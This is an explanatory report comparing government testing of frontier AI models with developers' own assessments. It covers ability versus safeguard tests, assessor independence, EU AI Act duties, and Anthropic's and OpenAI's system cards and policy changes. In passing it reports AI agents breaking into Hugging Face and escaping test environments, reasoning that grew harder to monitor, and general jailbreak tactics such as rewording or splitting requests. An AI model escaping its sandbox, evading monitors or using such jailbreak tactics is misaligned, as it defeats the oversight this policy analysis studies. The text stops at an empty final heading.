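# Government evaluation of frontier AI models and developer self-assessment

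## What it means to evaluate a frontier AI model, and who can do it

Developers, the companies that train AI models, test their most capable models before releasing them. They check, among other things, whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical or biological weapon. Each developer decides from its own results whether the model is safe enough to sell, which is called self-assessment. The government of a country where people will use the model has to decide whether to accept this self-assessment. It may take the developer's word, ask for the documents, or seek a second opinion from an outside organisation. It may also carry out a government evaluation, in which a public body tests the model with its own staff or appoints experts to test it and report back.

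A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its results on a broad set of standard tests are no more than a year behind the best. An unchanged model can therefore drop out of the frontier as other models improve. The paper defines the frontier by ability because ability bears more directly on risk than the money or computing power used in training.

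EU law instead uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate these models. The Commission's guidelines include any model that can generate language and whose training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Within this large class, the Act singles out models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm that the most capable models can pose, such as harm to public health or public security that spreads through the many products using the same model.

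"Evaluation" also needs a definition, because people use the word for different activities. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any measurement or analysis of the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, and verification as checking whether a particular claim is true. The difference matters to a government because an official who confirms that a developer ran the tests in its report has verified a claim, but has learned nothing about the model that the developer did not already know.

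### Three questions in a cyber test

Suppose testers want to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into company networks. They set up a practice network of a few computers, leave a security flaw in one of them, give the model access to a command line, and tell it to fetch a file from the innermost machine. They also cut the network off from the internet, which is harder than it sounds. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), an article in a Portuguese business newspaper, reports that more than 700 OpenAI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) worked together during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Once the network is closed, the testers run the exercise many times and count how often the model gets the file.

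The count is evidence of what the model can do, but successes are much stronger evidence than failures. A model that fetches the file has the ability, while one that fails may have been given a poor prompt, too few tools or too little time. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts and tools, longer runs and sometimes further training. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British testing body, listed evaluators' tendency to underestimate what a system can do as an open research problem.

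A model may also fail a test because it refuses to do the task. To keep people from using a model's dangerous abilities, developers add safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. Safeguards interfere with ability tests because a refusal gets the same score as an inability to do the task. For this reason, developers frequently give the US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, as CAISI stated in May 2026.

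A separate test checks whether the safeguards hold. Testers use the version that the public will get and act as a criminal would. They reword the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or claim to be security staff checking their own network. Then they count how often the model still helps. The UK paper describes tests ranging from automated or manual attacks on the whole system to close study of a single safeguard, and it acknowledges that the safeguards of 2023 could not stop a determined attacker.

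Ability and restraint can come apart, and a case from chemistry shows it with numbers. Scale AI, a private AI data company, worked with the US body on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. As FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports, Scale tried the questions on roughly 30 frontier models. The models got about half of them right and the best reached about 67%. That is a finding about ability. Scale also found that models which recognised a question as open to misuse went on to answer it in most cases, which is a finding about safeguards. A single score for "safety" would have blurred the two. (The figures are the company's own.)

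Suppose that in the cyber test, the model fetches the file in 30% of runs without safeguards, and with safeguards it helps the pretend criminal in one attempt out of a hundred. These results aren't enough to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). If the developer closes the account after three attempts, the chance is about 3%. The risk therefore depends heavily on facts about the service that the test didn't measure. Even a good estimate of that risk leaves open how many people would try, whether they could have done the damage with other tools, and what network defenders would gain from the same model. Test results also can't determine how much possible harm is worth how much benefit, so someone has to make that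 judgment.

Developers try to settle part of this in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which they must add further safeguards. They set these thresholds in their safety frameworks, the published rules on what they test for and what they do when a model has a dangerous ability. Choosing a threshold takes the same kind of judgment, made earlier and usually by the developer, even though the later decision then looks like a simple measurement.

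According to the British body's founding paper, its evaluations do not aim to designate any system as "safe", and it takes no responsibility for release decisions. It measures and leaves that judgment to others. Martino Lena (2026), in the opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a developer takes a position not only when it decides what "safe" means, but also when it decides what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She has a point, because the last two are decisions about measurement. A developer that ends elicitation after ten hours has judged that ten hours are enough. But other testers can spend a hundred hours on the same model and find that ten were too few, whereas no further testing can show that a 1% failure rate is acceptable.

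### Four possible assessors

Four kinds of assessor could run the same cyber test: the developer, an evaluator the developer pays, an evaluator the government appoints, or the government's own staff. Control distinguishes them better than skill does, because all four might employ equally good engineers.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) divides control over an evaluation into two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how. Infrastructure authority is control of the resources a test needs, including computing power, data, money and access to the model. An institution can have either without the other. In a joint exercise of national AI safety institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model. By their account, the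 EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, did the opposite in the joint exercises, running tests that others had designed. A government that wants to rely on a result needs to know who held each kind of authority, who sees the result and who can act on it.

| Assessor | Who chooses the tests | Who grants access to the model | Who sees the results | Who can act on them |
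|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer, which already holds the model | The developer; outsiders see what it publishes | The developer |
| An evaluator the developer pays | The evaluator, within a scope that the developer can influence | The developer, by contract | The developer; others as far as the contract allows | The developer |
| An evaluator the government appoints | The government and the evaluator | The developer, under legal duty in the EU and by agreement elsewhere | The government; others if it publishes | The Commission in the EU; elsewhere mostly the developer |
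| The government's own staff | The public body | The developer, under legal duty in the EU and by agreement in the US and the UK | The public body, which may share them with the developer or publish them | The Commission in the EU; in the US and the UK mostly the developer |

The developer can examine its model more closely than anyone else, but its claims about the model are the least credible. It publishes its results and its judgment of the risk in a system card, and readers outside the company see only what the card contains. When the UK government founded its institute in 2023, it observed that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, and that no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results.

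Hiring an outside evaluator helps with this, but perhaps less than one would expect. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that a developer can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgment on methods and interpretation and can report what they find without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. They add two practical conditions, that the evaluators can run and repeat the tests and that their institution lasts long enough to keep doing so. Whether a paid evaluator meets all these conditions depends on the contract.

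Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in November 2026 that the EU's AI Act obliges the developer of a very capable model to use external experts to test it, and that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they were doing so, ECO reports. Where a developer picks and pays those experts, the second row of the table describes their position. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer form, embedded evaluation, which would give outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Until now, outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. Embedded evaluation would let them see more, but it would not by itself change who can act on the findings.

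An evaluator appointed by the government may do the same work as one hired by the developer, and may even be the same firm, but it reports to the government. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Their findings go to the Commission, which can order changes and impose fines.

Some tests draw on secret knowledge, about weapons for instance, that private evaluators usually lack, and the UK paper argues that only governments can run these tests. In the US and the UK, though, government staff work with the developer's consent and cannot stop a release. The British institute is not a regulator. In the US, a presidential order of June 2026 on government access to new models states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

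Such tests can still lead to changes in a model. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for private auditors, credit the British and American bodies with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But the developers had to be willing, and the public may never learn what happened. The US body has stopped publishing its findings on models, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026.

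### How the public bodies came about

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented it as the first in the world. It is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States and Singapore created bodies for the same purpose at about that time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as a move away from the word "safety". By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though much of its published work carries the older name. Its task is still to evaluate models under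 voluntary agreements, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The EU chose legislation, which took longer. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages (EEAS, *Safer and more transparent AI*). Developers of general-purpose models have had obligations under it since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In the same week, the White House finalised a framework for voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

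The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, about agents that had escaped from test environments. The companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

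## How developers assess their own models

A developer's self-assessment begins with its safety framework, which it writes before the model exists. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework that covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (work on building better AI). It sets two capability thresholds for each, called High and Critical. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that also sets thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

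The thresholds are descriptions in words. OpenAI puts a model at the High level in cybersecurity if it can write working remote attacks on well-defended systems through flaws unknown to the software's makers (zero-day exploits), or give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. No single test measures this, so staff have to choose tests whose results they will accept as signs of the ability and set a score for each that would worry them. OpenAI calls such a score an "indicative threshold".

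Testing starts while the model is still in training. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested two partly trained snapshots and the finished model for dangerous abilities, according to the system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Early tests matter because the developer's own staff use a model before any customer does, and a model that is good at hacking can do damage from inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) deals with this danger.

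Staff then compare the results with the thresholds and choose safeguards to match, and someone senior decides whether to release the model. According to thezvi's account of the procedure for Opus 4.6, one team at Anthropic evaluates the model for specific abilities, another criticises the first team's conclusions, and the case goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer and then to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who makes the final decision. The developer then publishes a system card, which can be very long. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi counted 244 pages in that model's card. The card can also change after release. OpenAI revised its card for GPT-6 Astra on three days in September 2026, once to correct results from a misconfigured health test.

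### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) states that Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, which concerns the making of known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones.

The argument that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 rests on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of Anthropic's most capable model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier and had judged that it fell short of CB-2. Across the full set of chemical and biological tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. In Anthropic's view, these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

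Developers can measure the gap between two models on the same tests, but whether the gap is modest and which weaknesses should disqualify a model are matters of judgment. The comparison is also subject to any doubt about the verdict on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held with some uncertainty in its *System Card* (2026) for that model. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had rewritten the CB-2 threshold around the phrase about scarce experts.

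Once Anthropic had settled on CB-1, its choice of safeguards followed fairly directly. Opus 5.5 received the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the versions of the stronger models that Anthropic sells to the general public.

The threshold for AI research is closer to a numerical one. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 but far from able to replace Anthropic's own scientists and engineers. Its internal measures also showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic may be able to measure the pace of its work directly, but it has to estimate AI's share of any increase because nobody can observe how fast it would have worked in the same months without AI.

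Anthropic adds that external testing gave findings consistent with this verdict. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that did some of that testing, had access to the model for ten business days through an API (an interface that lets outside programs use a model). It gave the model five tasks to assess whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic's use of "consistent" is therefore accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the testing confirmed the verdict.

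Developers rely most on judgment when they assess misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic tests its models in thousands of simulated scenarios, and Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). But the company bases its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe is low on a long argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The argument has eight main claims, most of them with likelihoods expressed in words. Test results inform several of the claims, but the likelihoods are Anthropic's judgments. For instance, it considers its models unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and thinks it very unlikely that it has overlooked severe misalignment that shows up in all situations. If it is wrong about the misalignment, it thinks its protections are "somewhat likely"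 to mitigate the harm. It lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The cyber results show how safeguards can make up for a model's low refusal rate. Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the commercial product's extra safeguards, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic released it with classifiers and temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to do what it should refuse) while it works to make the classifiers block fewer harmless requests.

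### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first warned publicly about Astra four weeks before its release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company reported that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI called Astra its first model at that level.

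Either of two conditions puts a model there. The model can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from nothing more than a general goal. (A hardened system is one whose makers have added extra defences.)

OpenAI began with automated tests. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI didn't trust the score because the flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled another published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI staff therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra still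 did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes longer trials that experts then ran on real software. They gave Astra a browser's source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but could not offer it any ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the commercial version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded 12 hours later. On a hardened operating system, it took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

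These measurements are impressive, but it is less clear whether they meet the definition of Critical, which requires "many" critical systems, not just a browser and an operating system. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A developer could have cited these limits as a reason to stay at High. OpenAI decided that the evidence as a whole placed Astra at Critical, and accepted the stricter duties that its framework attaches to that level.

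Those duties required OpenAI to guard against criminals using the model and against the model taking unauthorised action. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it held back a large training run until 28 August. It trained Astra to refuse more reliably, and the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also added programs that monitor the model's reasoning and can stop a task, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

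OpenAI decided to release Astra, writing that it believes the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". *Path to Astra* gives no figure for the remaining risk or for how much risk would have been too much. OpenAI also reported evidence against that belief in the system card, where it said Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. It still released the model and treated good behaviour acquired in training as the main protection. Martino Lena uses this decision as an example of a choice that more evaluators or better science would not automatically settle.

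Developers also use judgment in details such as scoring. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of the laboratory know-how that a novice would need to make a known biological weapon. Because the model refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts each refusal as a success.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
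| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on and little-known knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On the 60-question test, Astra falls well short of the threshold on its actual answers and clears it only when OpenAI counts the refusals, which make up about 16 of the questions. This scoring rule raises the number of tests on which Astra exceeds the threshold from two to three, out of four. Martino Lena describes the rule as a choice between overstating an ability and missing it, and she finds OpenAI's choice defensible. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested a pre-release version of Astra, excludes refused questions from its scoring and got 57.8% on its virology test. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies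 might change its mind.

Most of the thresholds in this table are based on measurements. OpenAI took the score that only the best fifth of human experts reach, from groups of 36, 19 and 12 specialists, and for the 60-question test it used the experts' most common answers. The Critical level in biology has no such measured basis. In one of the four tests, the model must predict how well three bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.75 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting one was difficult. Astra's better result, from a version trained not to refuse, was 0.45. That gap is wide enough that the exact threshold hardly matters yet, but it will matter a great deal for a later model that scores 0.7.

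### What EU law requires

In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk is no longer free to skip this work. Article 55 of the AI Act imposes four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks on it to find its weaknesses, and to document those attacks;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
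- to protect the model and the hardware behind it with adequate cybersecurity.

The article does not specify which abilities are too dangerous or which test result should stop a release. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

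A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter promises to do roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI do under their own frameworks, and to show the results to a regulator. It writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office. For every model, it must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It defines risk levels in advance and explains which it would accept. If a model exceeds the accepted levels, the company must reduce the risk before going ahead. The chapter also sets rules for when to bring in external evaluators and deadlines for first reporting an incident, from two days for a grave disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

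The other main document is the model report, which the company normally sends to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the EU market. In it, the company describes its tests and safeguards and explains why it believes the remaining risk is acceptable. Many system cards lack that explanation. In a model report, OpenAI would have to justify its sentence about "sufficiently" minimised risk, and an official could question the justification.

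Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act still applies to Meta, and a developer that hasn't signed the Code has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

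How much the Code constrains a signatory is debatable. Martino Lena points out that it names the steps at which a company must disclose something but largely lets the company define what is relevant. The company must justify its criteria for acceptable risk, but it has room to decide how much justification is enough. On her reading, developers could meet the requirements whether they disclosed little or chose to disclose a great deal. The law has made self-assessment compulsory but left most of the judgments described above to the developer.

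### The case for self-assessment

A legislator has good reasons to leave so much to the companies it wants to control, and the Astra documents illustrate most of them.

Developers can check for memorized test answers more easily than outside evaluators because they know what went into their models. OpenAI could suspect that its model's perfect score on ExploitBench came partly from memory, and it could build a new test from flaws disclosed after the training data ended. When UK AISI measured how well Astra solves mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, it could only note that the model might have seen such problems before and that the estimate might therefore be too high.

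Developers also have an advantage in timing. OpenAI had its first serious evidence about Astra's hacking ability in early August, before there was a product to inspect, and could tighten the conditions of further training at once. An official who receives the finished model a week before launch can't do that. If some of the danger arises during training and internal use, as it did at Hugging Face, an evaluation just before release comes too late for that part, however good the evaluators are.

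Good tests also need a lot of computing power and time. Astra's attack on the browser took 41 hours and used up to 64 helper agents, and it would have counted as a failure if the trial had ended after the first day. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5. UK AISI reported that limited time had made its analysis of Astra less thorough, and that it had not finished testing whether the model can evade monitoring while working as an agent. Public bodies could buy more computing power, but they would still need the developer's help to run the model at full strength.

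Developers can also fix the problems they find in testing. If a model gives in to four jailbreaks out of ten, an outside evaluator can report it, but the developer can retrain the model, add a classifier, test again and repeat this until the results improve. Developers test and repair models as part of the same daily work, so taking testing away from the people who do the repairs would probably make models less safe.

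The last argument for self-assessment is that it keeps responsibility with the developer. Article 55 puts duties on the company that develops the model, sells it and profits from it. If a public body tested every model and cleared it for sale, the developer could answer any later complaint by pointing to the clearance, and would have less reason to look for problems the official tests had missed. A company that must defend its own assessment has reason to make it thorough, at least where a regulator can punish it for a bad one.

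Self-assessment can also produce findings that the company presumably did not want. OpenAI declared its new flagship model a critical danger in cybersecurity on mixed evidence, delayed parts of its development and disclosed that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI chose what to publish, which is a reason not to rely on the developer alone. The arguments for self-assessment based on knowledge, timing and repair still hold when someone else checks the work. But a developer's advantage in computing power and access lasts only as long as it declines to share them with outside evaluators.

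## Why a developer's own assessment can mislead

A developer can know its model better than anyone else and still publish a misleading assessment. It may gain more from a release than it would lose if the release went badly. It may have written the standard by which it judges the model, and be free to change it. It may publish only some of its results, or it may be wrong. These problems can all occur in one company at the same time, but they call for different remedies. A larger fine does little to correct a company that sincerely believes its model is harmless, and sincerity doesn't prevent mistakes such as leaving a test network open to the internet.

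### Incentives

A short calculation shows how a developer's interest can differ from everyone else's. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a developer gains B by releasing a model now. With probability p the release causes harm L, and the developer bears a share s of that harm through damages and lost customers. Other people bear the rest. If the developer looks only at its own accounts, it prefers to release when

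B > s · p · L

For society the harm counts in full, whoever ends up paying for it, so society should want the release only when

B > p · L

Suppose a developer would gain 200 million euros by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing 100 billion euros of harm, and would bear 5% of that harm itself. The expected harm is 1 billion euros, of which the developer expects to bear 50 million. Its gain is well above its own share of the expected harm but far below the total, so it releases a model that society should want it to hold back. The developer can make this decision while honestly estimating the risk at 1%, as an impartial expert would.

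The second inequality understates the benefit of the release, because B leaves out what customers gain from a good model. If having the model now were worth another 900 million euros to them, the total benefit would be 1.1 billion euros, and society should want the release after all. But the developer would still be leaving 95% of the harm out of its decision.

The same gap affects how hard a developer looks for problems. Suppose another month of testing and repair would cost the developer 100 million euros in delayed sales and cut p from 1% to 0.5%. That month would spare society 500 million euros of expected harm but save the developer only 25 million, so the developer stops testing and can truthfully report that its tests found nothing alarming.

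Liability is the most direct way to raise s. In the example, holding the model back would be better for the developer only if it had to bear more than 20% of the harm. Courts can impose that share only if the victims can show that the model caused their loss, which is difficult when a criminal has used several tools. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, although the largest developers are far from this limit. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

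The EU can fine a developer that breaks its rules up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. For a developer with annual sales of 40 billion euros, the maximum is 1.2 billion, and in the example a 12.5% chance of paying it would remove the advantage of releasing. But a developer that follows the rules and still causes harm may owe nothing.

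Reputation can influence developers faster than a court can. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims that he asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes this mechanism but points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of. A more serious limit is that reputation depends only on what people outside the company can see.

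Competition raises B, because a developer loses more from a delay when a rival is about to launch. At an AI summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, Henna Virkkunen told reporters that global competition was so fierce that companies did not seem to be giving enough time and resources to testing their models, according to the Greek business site Newmoney. She also said that evaluating the models was getting harder and took a lot of expertise and time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. If both remarks are right, competition is reducing the time developers have for testing just as they need more of it. Virkkunen gave no figures, and she speaks for the institution that enforces the rules, so her remarks are an informed impression rather than a measurement. Anthropic did tell Business Insider that "heightened competition" was one reason for weakening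 its own safety policy earlier in the year, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic's conduct in November is evidence against the simple calculation. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's stock market debut, Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. He called the delays costly and said no incident had forced the decision. A company that bore 5% of the harm and cared only about that share would be very unlikely to do this. Anthropic's managers may care about the other 95%, or they may expect to bear much more of the harm than the example assumes.

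Such restraint is hard to rely on because the company also decides when it ends. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic will review its training delay in January and extend it if it is dissatisfied with its own progress. Thezvi writes that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interest and sometimes doesn't. Amodei (2026) doesn't ask governments to rely on developers' restraint either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and he wants government agencies or third parties to carry out mandatory tests. The inequality suggests that a cautious company would ask for this because it loses less by waiting when its rivals have to wait too.

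### Control over the standard

A developer's report that a model is below a threshold is only as useful as the threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how far a developer can change its own standard, and that it can have good reasons for doing so.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't have the required safeguards ready before a model reached the next capability threshold. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

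The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem, because the overall risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic therefore kept some of its earlier commitments as plans that it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. It turned the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

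In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added some reasons from experience. It had expected that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that this would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, some models came close to a threshold, and no one could tell whether they had crossed it. Governments had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for a single company to build. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

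The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Many readers had taken the pledge as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

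Williams and Freund also report an argument for relaxing the policy. Under the old version, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause. A strict standard can make an assessment less honest when the company that has to meet it also does the measuring. Relaxing the standard removes some of that temptation, but it also requires less of the company.

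A developer can change a rule soon after it becomes hard to show that a model complies with it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for AI research. The old policy set the threshold at models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with one for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had previously used that measure for the next threshold up.

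Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 against the new threshold in September. Its policy no longer requires it to determine whether the model could do the work of a junior researcher. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the most immediate dangers of misaligned models. Anthropic now only recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument of this kind. However, it had already published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and the new policy introduced Risk Reports that must cover similar ground. There is also no evidence that Anthropic removed the threshold to avoid a particular verdict, but outsiders can't rule that out when the assessed company controls the standard.

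By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. One revision gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports. Another stated explicitly that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit. Anthropic paused in November, but outsiders had no pledge that would have let them predict this, and they have none to cite if it decides against pausing next time.

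Opinions on version 3.0 differ. Thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is basically replacing hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable, and that it changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive, because they had already thought an actual pause unlikely, Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that a company won't keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

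According to a later entry in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set itself a goal in February of finding jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws). It built an automated system, compared the system's findings with those of the participants, and in October declared the goal completed ahead of schedule. The goal was ambitious and Anthropic may well have met it, but the company chose the goal and the comparison and also judged the result. Its own policy points towards a different arrangement, in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate.

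### Selective reporting

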